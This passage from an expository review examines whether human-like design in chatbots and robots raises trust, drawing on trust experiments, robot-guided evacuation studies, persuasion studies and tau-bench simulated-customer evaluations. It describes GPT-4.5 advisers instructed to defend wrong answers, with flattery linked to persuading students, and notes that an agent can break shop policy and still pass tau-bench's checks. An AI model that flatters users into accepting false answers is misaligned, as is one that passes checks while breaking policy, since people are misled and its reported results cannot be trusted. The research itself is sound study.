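| Reoffending | 40% | 41% |
| Dating | 45% | 52% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, nor was any difference in accuracy. But with about 30 people per group, the study could have detected only a large effect. The seven-point gap for dating could be chance or a real effect that matters in practice.

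People's impressions changed slightly. In the dating task, those with human-like advisers agreed more that AI could help them complete tasks with less effort. In the income task, they felt more strongly that they had made their own decisions. But Tsuchiya and Baba asked ten questions about each of three tasks, so one or two differences of this size would be unsurprising even if the faces and names had no effect. One participant also complained that "The third agent, William, felt a bit pushy."

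### Adding a voice

The main feature these chatbots lacked, compared with call-centre AI, was a voice. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), an experiment by researchers mostly at Google, tested the effect of adding one on 2,165 Americans. Each participant put 20 ready-made questions to what looked like a language model, such as whether it was safe to take the drug Topamax with Tylenol. The questions covered health, medications, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone saw the same answers on screen, but half the participants also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud.

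People who heard the voice rated the system as more human-like and its answers as more accurate. Since the words were identical, the voice raised trust in the answers without improving them. This is the clearest case of unearned trust among the chatbot studies, even though the voice was an ordinary synthetic one. A professional voice clone like those Voices sells might raise trust further, but the experiment didn't compare voices.

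The voice had no general effect on the other measures of trust. People who heard it did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall, or think a wrong answer would be less risky. They were also about as likely as others to say that they would check the answers elsewhere. If they meant it, the voice may have done little harm, because they could still discover that an answer was wrong. But people who say in a questionnaire that they would check may not do so, and a customer on the phone may have nowhere to check.

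The experiment also varied whether the system introduced its answers with "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Using "I" didn't make the system seem more human or make its answers seem more accurate in general. With "I", people rated answers about medications as more accurate and less risky, but answers about careers as less accurate and riskier. The researchers suggest that people might hear "I" as an expert speaking about medications, but as someone giving an opinion about careers. These results are too mixed to support the broad claim that human-likeness lowers perceived risk, though Reani and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence for it.

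Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) report in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* that the voice had the same effects in four generations of people aged 18 to 77. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, trusted the system least and thought it least human-like, but the voice raised their ratings too. The analysis isn't an independent replication, because it used 1,485 of the participants from the original experiment.

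### People who see a person in the machine

Researchers consistently find a link with trust when they ask people how human a machine seems instead of changing its design. In the financial experiment, perceived human-likeness correlated at 0.39 with cognitive trust and 0.59 with affective trust. In the voice experiment, people who saw the system as more human-like also thought it more trustworthy, although neither the voice nor the word "I" changed how trustworthy people found it overall.

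Reani and colleagues conclude that human-like cues work indirectly, by making the chatbot seem more human, which makes people trust it. This could be right, but the correlations can't establish it. Participants rated human-likeness and trust in the same questionnaire after the same conversation, so someone who had enjoyed it might have rated both highly. Some people also tend to give high ratings whatever the question. Participants who claimed to know more about finance rated the chatbot as more human-like, trusted it more in both ways and thought its recommendation riskier, an odd combination that this tendency would at least partly explain.

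The experiment doesn't refute the indirect route either. Friendly writing, the most effective cue, raised perceived human-likeness by about 0.18 standard deviations. If the correlations between perceived human-likeness and trust were entirely causal, that should have raised cognitive trust by about 0.07 standard deviations (0.18 × the correlation of 0.39) and affective trust by about 0.10. With 1,256 participants divided between two writing styles, the margin of error is about 0.11, so the experiment could easily have missed both effects. But effects that small wouldn't matter much to a contact centre choosing how its chatbot should write.

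Surveys of ordinary use also have difficulty separating cause from effect. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025), in *Personality over Precision*, surveyed 173 Americans, of whom 113 used both ChatGPT and Google daily and 60 used only Google daily. On a five-point scale, the daily ChatGPT users agreed more strongly that ChatGPT was trustworthy (4.30 versus 3.47) and that it had human-like qualities (3.97 versus 3.03). Perhaps the human-like qualities led them to trust it, but it is just as plausible that people who found ChatGPT useful started using it daily, and that regular use made it seem more familiar and human.

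The daily ChatGPT users also leaned towards preferring it for being human-like "despite incorrect or misleading information". They gave almost the same score when the reason was conversation or ease of use. They may simply like ChatGPT and be willing to give its human-likeness as one of several reasons.

People's trust in a machine and reliance on it can change while their beliefs about its mind stay the same, which gives some reason to doubt that seeing a mind in a machine is what makes people trust it. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 people to watch either no video or a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion video led people to credit the models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions. The machine and tool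 videos did not change those beliefs, but they did affect how far people trusted the models' output. In a second study with 604 people, the machine video made participants less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. However, the videos changed what people had heard about language models, and changing a model's own voice or manner might have a different effect.

### Why the results differ

| | What changed | Did it seem more human? | Reported trust | Behaviour |
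|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roesler and colleagues | Robots' human-like features | Not pooled here | Rose | No consistent gain in task performance |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Chatbot's name, picture, style, timing and warmth | Yes | No overall rise | Same amount entrusted |
| Reani and colleagues | Chatbot's name, photo and writing style | Yes | No detectable change | Not measured |
| Tsuchiya and Baba | Advisers' names, faces and tone | Yes, in a separate check | Not measured directly | No detectable change in reliance |
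| *Believing Anthropomorphism* | Voice added to text | Yes | Answers seemed more accurate, but overall trust did not rise | Not measured |

Results for robots and chatbots may differ partly because a robot study can compare a humanoid with a bare mechanical arm. The plainest chatbot in the six-country experiment was still GPT-4o, which understood people's questions and answered in fluent sentences. Most people in the first study had found GPT-4o human-like without any added warmth or emojis. The experiment compared a human-like chatbot with a slightly more human-like one, and their ratings differed by only about a third of a standard deviation. It didn't measure how much trust fluent conversation itself creates, compared with a menu or a form.

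This limits how strongly the chatbot results count against naive realism. If fluency alone makes people think of a capable person, as the five-step argument about human cues suggests, then both groups had already made that mistake, with or without a name on the chatbot. The results do count against the narrower worry that each added human touch increases trust. Removing a chatbot's name and emojis would probably do very little to prevent overtrust.

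Robots also have bodies, and people usually meet them in the same room. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues say that voices and bodies might provoke stronger reactions than text, and the voice experiment gives this some support. But the robot estimate has a wide interval, and small samples are common in robot research. If researchers were more likely to publish small studies when they found a striking effect, the pooled average would be too high.

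The choice of measure matters too, because someone can think an answer sounds more accurate without deciding to act on it. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance for this reason. Among the chatbot studies, the positive result came from ratings of accuracy, while the two studies that measured behaviour found no detectable change. Human-like design may affect only what people say, or the voice may explain the difference, since the accuracy study added one and the behavioural studies used text. Giving people spoken and written versions of the same advice, and recording which answers they follow, would separate these explanations.

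The lack of a clear effect on trust does not seem limited to everyday topics. People talking about food have little reason to think hard about trust, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to medical or financial advice. But Reani and colleagues used financial advice and still found no direct effect on trust. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants switched to the AI's answer less often when judging defendants than when guessing incomes, perhaps because they took the court cases more seriously, but faces and names made no detectable difference in either task. All the serious decisions in these studies were imaginary, however, and someone about to move her real savings may become more careful, or may want reassurance and find it in a machine's friendly manner.

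None of the chatbot experiments followed people long enough to show whether their trust adjusts to results. Conversations in the six-country study lasted about five minutes. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants saw 50 cases but were told the right answers only for three practice ones, so they had little chance to learn which advice was good. An operator may work with the same system for months. Her first impression of its voice could fade as she sees its mistakes, or it could make her less inclined to look for them.

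The participants were also users or advice-takers, not people responsible for running the machine. A caller hears the AI's warm voice and has only her own problem to think about, while the supervisor, who is following three other calls, may see a transcript and an alert. The voice experiment therefore gives more reason to worry about the caller than about the supervisor, unless the supervisor listens in.

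### What a trust game cannot measure

A trust game measures how much people will risk on a partner. Players don't have to judge whether an answer is right, and the partner's kindness matters more than its competence. A chatbot could return the points generously and still explain a refund policy badly. The *d* of 0.002 is good evidence that human-like design did not make people more willing to take this risk, but it is not evidence that their trust was calibrated.

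Even a perfect measure of average trust could miss a loss of calibration. In a hypothetical example, operators follow 80% of the advice from a reliable plain system and 40% from an unreliable plain one. The maker then gives both systems a pleasant human manner, and operators follow 60% of the advice from each. Average reliance is still 60%, so a researcher who looked only at the average would find no effect, even though operators no longer rely more on the reliable system.

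To detect this, researchers would have to vary both the machine's reliability and its human-likeness, then check whether the human-like design narrows the gap in trust between reliable and unreliable machines. None of these chatbot experiments did so. The financial chatbot made a single recommendation, and Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers were all equally accurate. Researchers also can't tell from average trust whether people can distinguish an adviser's right answers from its wrong ones.

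These studies also measured trust in a machine's ability, and their results may not apply to trust in a machine as a stand-in for a person. In the six-country experiment, emojis and irregular pauses didn't make the chatbot seem more competent, but such features could still make a simulated customer seem more like a real one.

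## Do people notice when a human-like machine is wrong?

Operators can protect themselves from a machine's mistakes by noticing when an answer is wrong, or by learning from past errors that the machine is unreliable and relying on it less. People are often bad at both, even with machines that barely resemble people, and they have sometimes caught more errors when the machine had a more human manner.

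### A robot guide in a staged fire

In 2016, Paul Robinette and his colleagues at Georgia Tech reported an experiment in which people followed a robot they had good reason to doubt. The robot led each participant to a conference room. For half of the 26 people in the main experiment, it first went into the wrong room and drove round in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. All 26 went that way instead of leaving through the marked doorway they had come in by.

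Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a brightly coloured robot, controlled by a hidden researcher, with red lights, white arms that served as pointers, and "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. Apart from the arms, it had little in common with a person, so the experiment is evidence that people can overtrust a robot, but not that human-likeness makes them do so. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) still listed the effect of anthropomorphism on evacuees as a question for future experiments.

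All 13 people who had seen the robot perform badly still followed it, but with so few people, the true share who would do so could be as low as about 75%. The robot's directions also led to a real exit, so they weren't wrong. If participants made a mistake, it was relying on a guide with a bad record when a marked exit was available. Some may have thought that a robot could get lost on the way to a meeting room and still know where the fire exits were.

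Another 16 people took part in smaller trials in which the robot performed worse. In some, it stopped moving and an experimenter said that it had broken down. In others, it pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of all 42 participants followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it and three left through the marked exit. Since everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, 11 of these 16 must have done so. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute, people questioned the directions only when the robot made obvious errors during the emergency.

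People may have followed the robot for reasons that have little to do with trusting it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists some that the researchers suggested. Participants may have known they were in no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to complete the experiment. A volunteer in a university study can reasonably assume that the researchers won't lead her into a fire, in which case she is trusting the researchers.

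Other explanations assume that participants were frightened. The Georgia Tech team thought participants might have seen the robot as an authority figure because they were under time pressure. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that danger makes people more willing to hand over responsibility, and notes that people did not follow a faulty robot in the team's earlier virtual experiments, where nothing could hurt them. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes people in emergencies as tense, confused and easily influenced. These explanations conflict with the idea that participants felt safe, and the experiment can't show which is right.

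### Later evacuation studies

A larger virtual experiment found that a robot's mistakes did matter. Nayyar and Wagner, in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, had 480 people walk through a simulated office. A robot with two pointing arms took them to a meeting room, either directly or in a figure of eight. After an emergency message, they had 40 seconds to get out. For some, a robot led the way to an exit, while for others, a series of stationary robots pointed the way. In half the conditions, a crowd ran in the opposite direction.

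| | Followed after a direct route | Followed after a figure of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Robot leads, no crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Robot leads, crowd runs the other way | 45% | 12% |
| Robots point, no crowd | 27% | 19% |
| Robots point, crowd runs the other way | 2% | 3% |

With about 60 people in each condition, the drop from 75% to 60% could be due to chance, but the drop from 45% to 12% is much too large for that. Perhaps people who doubted the robot still followed it when they had no better idea, but followed a crowd instead when there was one. In Robinette's experiment, people could have taken the marked exit, but nobody else was using it.

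Some people may not have recognised the mistake. When Nayyar and Wagner asked pilot participants to rate the robot after the roundabout route, only 64% said it had guided them badly.

People don't automatically follow physical robots in an evacuation, and the rate has varied widely between experiments. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm around 112 unsuspecting people, and about 95% followed a robot's guidance to a distant, less familiar exit. The study mainly compared individuals with groups and one way of guiding them with another, so it doesn't show whether earlier mistakes by the robot would have put people off. In another team's simulated evacuation, which Wagner cites, only about 12% of evacuees followed the robot.

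### Trust after errors

Ewart de Visser and his colleagues tested more directly whether trust in human-like machines falls more slowly. In three experiments published in 2016, participants received gradually less reliable advice from a computer, an avatar or a human. Trust in the more human-like agents declined less, especially when participants faced more uncertainty. These differences largely disappeared when the agents made human-like attempts to repair trust.

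De Visser's experiments are the best evidence here that human-likeness can weaken calibration, because as the advice became less reliable, trust in the human-like advisers fell more slowly. This may be partly because of what people expected. If they assume that a computer will be nearly perfect, its first errors make them revise their expectations more than the same errors by a person would. A slower fall in trust can also be useful, because people sometimes abandon a good tool after one small mistake, but in these experiments the advice kept getting worse.

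In an older flight-simulator experiment, Parasuraman and Miller (2004) compared polite and rude automation, some of it reliable and some not. People trusted the polite but unreliable version about as much as the rude but reliable one, and performed about as well with it. Politeness therefore made up for poor reliability, but this comparison doesn't show that it stopped people from noticing the unreliability. They may have trusted both polite versions more than the rude ones and still preferred the reliable polite version to the unreliable one.

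Later studies of politeness have had mixed results. In 2023, Guyton, Pak and Rovira found that people performed better with less polite automation when it did more of the decision-making for them. They suggested that a blunt machine makes people less sure of themselves and therefore more willing to comply.

People can also rely less on a tool as it makes more errors, but not by enough. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw an AI tool make ten attempts to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid to use the tool themselves, for a $0.50 reward if it succeeded. Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

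If participants had expected the success rates they had just seen, those chances would have been worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. The value fell by $0.20, but the bids fell by only $0.06. By this measure, people relied on the tool too little at first and then adjusted too little. This calculation is only a rough guide, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so.

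Half the participants saw the tool fail on the simplest diagrams, and the other half saw it fail on the most complex. Anyone who judged the tool as they would a person should have been more alarmed by failures on simple diagrams, since a person who can't draw three connected boxes probably can't draw seven. But bids were only slightly lower after failures on simple diagrams, at $0.23 compared with $0.25, and the difference could be due to chance. The tool had no name or face and didn't converse, so people may have had little reason to judge it as a person.

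### Advisers that are always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied advisers that could argue. In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions by text with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first three experiments, the adviser was the language model GPT-4.5, and the researchers told it which answer to defend.

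Over the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, 95% adopted the adviser's answer if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong.

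Students had been very unsure about that last question, and about 40% would have switched by chance. Even so, 61% switched, a high share for an adviser that was wrong four times out of four. The same students rated it 2.5 out of 7 when asked how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation.

When another 128 students did the same without learning the correct answers, the adviser's record made no difference. The three figures were 90%, 88% and 89%. Students did rate the always-right adviser as wrong less often than the others, so they had picked up something about its quality, but they didn't act on it. Someone can notice that an answer looks wrong and still use it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it, and points out that few studies measure the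 first two directly.

The third experiment made persuasion harder. The last question was now one the student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Some of the 420 students had conversations as before, while others saw only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer.

| Share who gave up a correct answer | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
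|---|---|---|
| Conversation, correct answers shown | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, correct answers not shown | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, correct answers shown | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, correct answers not shown | 19% | 16% |

The adviser's record again mattered only when students got feedback. Without feedback, students in conversations followed the always-wrong adviser slightly more often, though this could be chance. In every row, more students accepted a false answer after a conversation than after a bare hint. That comparison is weak evidence about human-likeness alone, because a conversation also supplies arguments, and the hint was labelled as the work of an AI.

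Jones and colleagues also looked for conversational habits that went with successful persuasion, and flattery was the most consistent. An adviser that flattered a student in its opening message was more likely to persuade her, even after the researchers adjusted for how she had begun the conversation. They did not assign flattery at random, so this is only a correlation. It also fits poorly with Eun-Ju Lee's finding that people were more suspicious of a computer that flattered them, although that suspicion disappeared when they were busy.

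These advisers were unusually dangerous because they were instructed to mislead. An ordinary customer-service agent makes fewer mistakes, and they are more often accidental. But a contact-centre supervisor, like the students who never saw the correct answers, usually doesn't find out whether the AI was right. She may hear it tell a caller that a fee can't be waived and never learn whether that was true. If the contact centre audited a sample of calls each day and showed her the results, she could learn from them.

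### Human and AI advisers

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisers, who were other participants with the same instructions. All the people receiving advice learned the correct answers. Advisers had either a perfect or a mixed record, and none was always wrong this time.

When the adviser was an AI, 90% of people adopted its last answer if it had always been right, and 55% did if its record was mixed. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be chance. People adjusted their reliance to the AI's record much more than to the humans'. That resembles de Visser's result, in which trust in agents that were more human responded less to failure. But reliance on the human advisers also had less room to fall, because even in the first conversation they persuaded only half of the people who disagreed with them,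 compared with 83% for the AI.

Participants were not told whether their adviser was a human or an AI. Nearly all of those with the AI guessed correctly, but those with a human did no better than chance, and 53% of them thought their adviser was an AI. That belief made no detectable difference to whether they changed their answer. The advisers' messages probably mattered more. The human advisers often knew little about the subject, and one supported a correct answer by saying that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". The AI's messages were about four times as long and full of mathematics.

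### Richer advice about used cars

An interface can make people follow more advice without being more human-like. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person saw 16 listings with advice from a language model that was right 75% of the time. Participants never learned the correct answers.

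The plainest interface gave a single verdict. The richest added one verdict based on the photographs and another based on specifications such as mileage, with an explanation for each. People using the richest interface followed more of the correct advice (77.4%, compared with 67.8% for the plainest) but overrode less of the wrong advice (35.4%, compared with 43.8%). They were right more often overall (66.9%, compared with 61.8%) because most of the advice was correct, though they would have been right 75% of the time if they had followed all of it.

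The differences in how people handled wrong advice across the experiment's four interfaces could be due to chance. The pattern is clearer for the separate verdicts, which reduced how often people overrode wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Almost all of their effect came from cases where the verdicts on the photographs and the specifications agreed. People took that agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the listings so that the advice was no more accurate when the verdicts agreed. Showing people conflicting verdicts had no effect.

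None of these interfaces had a face, a voice or a friendly manner, so the experiment can't show what those features do. But in the experiment, as in the invented example of 400 pieces of advice, accuracy rose while people caught fewer errors. At these rates, the richest interface would do more harm than good if the model were right less than about 47% of the time. A warm voice could have the same effect if callers or supervisors took it as a sign that somebody had checked the answer. Testing that would require counting responses to right and wrong advice separately, as Mishra and colleagues did.

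### A polite chatbot

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* (2024), made that separate count for a chatbot with a more human manner. They gave 120 students 30 difficult multiple-choice questions and help from a simulated chatbot, which gave false but plausible answers to nine of them. Asked who designed Hearst Castle in California, for example, it might correctly name the architect Julia Morgan or invent an Italian immigrant called Giancarlo Fabbroni. For some students, the chatbot's answers included polite phrases such as "With respect". After each question, all the students saw for a second and a half whether their choice was correct.

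The polite chatbot misled students less often. Pak and colleagues report that students using it were slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones (0.80 compared with 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) and more cautious about accepting answers. Students rated the two chatbots about equally trustworthy, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the difference.

The effect may be larger than those scores suggest. The paper gives the share of questions on which students accepted a right answer as 62% for the polite chatbot, and the share on which they accepted a false one as 20%. These appear to be shares of all 30 questions. If students had accepted only 62% of the right answers, they couldn't have averaged more than about 67% on the quiz, but they averaged 69%. Dividing by the number of right and false answers shown gives these rates:

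- **Neutral chatbot:** students accepted about 91% of right answers and 83% of false ones.
- **Polite chatbot:** students accepted about 89% of right answers and 67% of false ones.

On this reading, politeness helped a good deal, but students still accepted most of the false information, and it would be misleading to call either group cautious.

It is less clear why politeness helped. Students with the polite chatbot found the quiz more mentally demanding, and Pak and colleagues think they paid more attention. The polite phrases may also have seemed odd in text that otherwise read like an encyclopedia entry. The researchers had also used a chatbot to rewrite the answers, which sometimes changed more than the tone. The polite version of the Fabbroni story ended by saying that his role "warrants polite further inquiry", which sounds like a hint that the story might be untrue.

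### Lost discrimination or greater readiness to follow

We can use the rates from these experiments to estimate *d′*, which measures how well people told right advice from wrong, and *c*, which is lower when people are more willing to follow advice, right or wrong.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars, single verdict | 68% | 56% | 0.3 | −0.3 |
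| Used cars, richest interface | 77% | 65% | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Quiz, neutral chatbot | 91% | 83% | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| Quiz, polite chatbot | 89% | 67% | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Reasoning questions, one-line hint | 25% | 32% | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| Reasoning questions, AI conversation | 81% | 48% | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Reasoning questions, human adviser | 65% | 33% | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Reasoning questions, AI adviser | 78% | 63% | 0.4 | −0.6 |

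These are rough estimates from group averages, and only neighbouring pairs are comparable. Jones and colleagues, for instance, counted only cases where the adviser disagreed with the participant. The figures for hints and AI conversations cover the first four questions answered by students in the third experiment who never saw the correct answers. The figures for human and AI advisers come from the last question of the fourth experiment.

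In the used-car experiment, people were more ready to follow the machine but hardly any better or worse at telling when it was right or wrong. With the polite chatbot, people were better at telling the difference and less ready to follow it, the opposite of what someone worried about human-like design would expect.

Students who argued with the AI accepted more of its advice than those who saw a hint, but they were also much better at telling when it was right. Unlike a hint, a bad argument may contain a step that the reader knows is false. This advantage depended on the reader's own knowledge. When Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments, they estimated that AI advisers arguing for the truth had a lead of about 17 percentage points with people who were 90% confident in their own answer, but only about one point with people who were 50% confident. An experienced supervisor might therefore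 learn much more from questioning an AI agent about a refund policy she knows well than from questioning it about one she doesn't.

Only the comparison between human and AI advisers hints that people are worse at telling right answers from false ones when the adviser is a machine. People accepted far fewer false answers from humans, but also fewer right ones. The gap between the two rates was 32 percentage points with humans and 15 with the AI, although that difference could be chance. The human advisers may have given themselves away, since they succeeded only 26% of the time when defending a false answer they had earlier rejected. A language model can defend a false answer as fluently as a true one, without the hesitation that often exposes a person who doesn't believe what she is saying. If this explains the difference, the danger comes from a way in which the model fails to imitate people.

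The table can't show whether people learn from a machine's record. The staged fire and the conversations without feedback suggest that they often don't, but neither experiment varied how human the machine seemed. De Visser's experiments did, and trust in the more human-like agents fell more slowly.

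## Does success with simulated users predict success with real ones?

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, students who never saw the correct answers couldn't learn from their adviser's record. A developer who tests a customer-service agent on simulated customers does get a score for every conversation, but the scores measure how the agent does with simulated customers, and she needs to know how it will do with real ones.

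Agents have usually succeeded less often with real people than with simulated ones on the same tasks, and the size of the gap has depended on the task and on who the people were. Simulated customers may be better for judging which of two agents is stronger than for predicting how often either will succeed, though there is less evidence for that.

Developers have good reasons to use simulated users anyway. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) points out that human role-players are slow, expensive and inconsistent. Replaying old conversations doesn't work well either, because a recorded "yes" or "that one" makes no sense if the new agent asks a different question.

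### How tau-bench tests an agent

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, give the example of Mei Davis, a customer of an online shop. Her instructions are to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. She is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The test then runs as follows:

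1. A language model reads the instructions and writes Davis's first message. The agent never sees the instructions.
2. The agent asks her questions, looks up her order in a database and consults the shop's policy, which allows only one return or exchange per delivered order.
3. It tells her how much each option would save, and uses a software tool to make the change she chooses.
4. The simulated customer ends the conversation when she has nothing more to ask.
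5. A program checks that the database shows the one correct result, a returned bottle refunded to the right credit card. It also checks that the agent's messages contain both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64.

These checks are fast and don't require anyone to judge the conversation, but they can miss mistakes. As Yao and colleagues note, an agent that returned the bottle without asking Davis to confirm would break the shop's policy and still pass.

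The simulated customer words things differently each time, so tau-bench also measures how consistently an agent succeeds. If it passes a task in *c* of *n* runs, the estimated chance that it would pass *k* runs in a row is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For example, an agent that passed six of eight runs would have a 54% chance (15 in 28) of passing two in a row. In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single run, but its average chance of passing eight in a row was about 25%. Agents have improved a great deal since then. On *J-tau*, the Japanese version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 84.5% on retail tasks, 90.7% on airline tasks and 99.4% on telephone support.

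*J-tau* also found that about 10% of the original airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the instructions didn't say which payment card to use, so the agent could only guess. The original scoring also left out runs in which the agent kept sending empty replies. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, scored 93.3% on airline tasks even though half its runs ended that way. Its score fell to 28.7% when empty and garbled replies were counted as failures.

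Simulated customers also make mistakes, and a developer who sees only the score would blame the agent for them. When the model GLM-5.2 failed 63 runs of the Japanese retail tasks, a language model acting as judge attributed 36 of the failures to the simulated customer and 23 to the agent.

### The same tasks with 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, by Xuhui Zhou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, is the most thorough comparison of simulated users with real people. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tau-bench tasks, with three conversations per task. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, also handled the tasks with 31 language models playing the customer.

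The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better than that with most of the general-purpose models, and succeeded up to 77.8% of the time. One likely reason is that simulated customers are easier to deal with, as these figures for GPT-4o suggest:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Containing polite words | 15.3% | 49.0% |
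| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Proposing a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, a human participant playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later couldn't say which order it was. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote in full sentences, specified the order and the refund method when it confirmed the return, and finished in three turns.

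In another task, the agent retrieved the wrong flight reservation. The human participant pointed this out, then repeated "Wrong reservation" until the agent understood. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised for a mistake it hadn't made and told the agent to add three bags to the booking, even though the agent had just said it was for a different trip. Across all the conversations, simulated customers used less accusatory language than people. Zhou and colleagues counted such reactions with word lists and did not check whether each one followed an error, so the examples show the difference more clearly than the counts do.

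People also tend to give information in smaller pieces when they are planning something. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations between people and AI assistants with 1,856 in which a language model played the user. Except when choosing gifts, the simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, while people developed the plan step by step.

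These are differences in functional fidelity because they change what the agent has to do. An agent that receives the right order number in the first message never has to show that it can find the order without one. Similarly, dental students did not have to ask about symptoms that the simulated patients volunteered.

Simulated customers also rated the agent more favorably than people did on the same survey, given after each conversation. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the length of the scale, and its overall performance higher by 18%. But it was slightly less likely than people to say that the agent had completed the task.

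Participants also disagreed with tau-bench's automatic check. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations the check marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as passes. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check misses much of what users care about. But a participant might be pleased with a refund that the shop's policy forbids, which a business would want to count as a failure. The business needs to know both whether the agent followed the rules and whether customers were satisfied.

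### A score for likeness to people

To compare the simulators, Zhou and colleagues built an index from six scores. Four describe the customer's behaviour: communication style, how it gives information, how it deals with uncertainty and questions, and how it reacts when things go wrong. For each feature, such as the share of polite messages, they compare the simulator's figure *M* with the human figure *H*:

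$$\text{match} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

Identical figures score 100. On the figures above, GPT-4o would score about 48 for politeness (2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100) and about 7 for short messages. Each behaviour score is the average of the scores for several such features.

The fifth score measures whether the agent succeeds equally often with simulated and human customers on tasks of similar difficulty. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five groups by difficulty and calculate the calibration error:

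$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\left|\hat{p}_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat{p}_{\text{human}}(b)\right|$$

Here *N* is the number of tasks, |*S_b*| is the number in group *b*, and the two *p̂* terms are the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers. Comparing the groups separately keeps opposite errors from canceling out in an average. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and the agent succeeds on 90% of them with simulated customers but 70% with people. On the other half, it succeeds on 30% with simulated customers and 50% with people. Its overall success rate is 60% with both kinds of customer, but the calibration error is 0.20.

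The sixth score, Eval, measures how closely the simulator's survey ratings match people's. The index is the average of all six, with the four behaviour scores labelled *D*1 to *D*4:

$$\text{index} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1 - \text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}}{6}$$

The best simulator was DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with an index of 76.0. This is the mean of its six scores, 45.1, 86.6, 74.5, 87.6, 74.3 and 88.1, the last of which comes from its calibration error of 0.119. Zhou and colleagues calculated a human score of 92.7 by comparing groups of participants with each other.

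| | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 | 42.3 |
| Giving information | 86.6 | 97.9 | 11.3 |
| Uncertainty and questions | 74.5 | 88.0 | 13.5 |
| Reactions to problems | 87.6 | 93.5 | 5.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 | 23.1 |
| Calibration of outcomes | 88.1 | 91.9 | 3.8 |
| Index | 76.0 | 92.7 | 16.7 |

A poor match in communication style accounts for more than two-fifths of the shortfall in the average score of 76.0, but DeepSeek-V3.1 came close to the human score on calibration. A developer who only wants to know how often her agent will succeed might reasonably care more about calibration than style.

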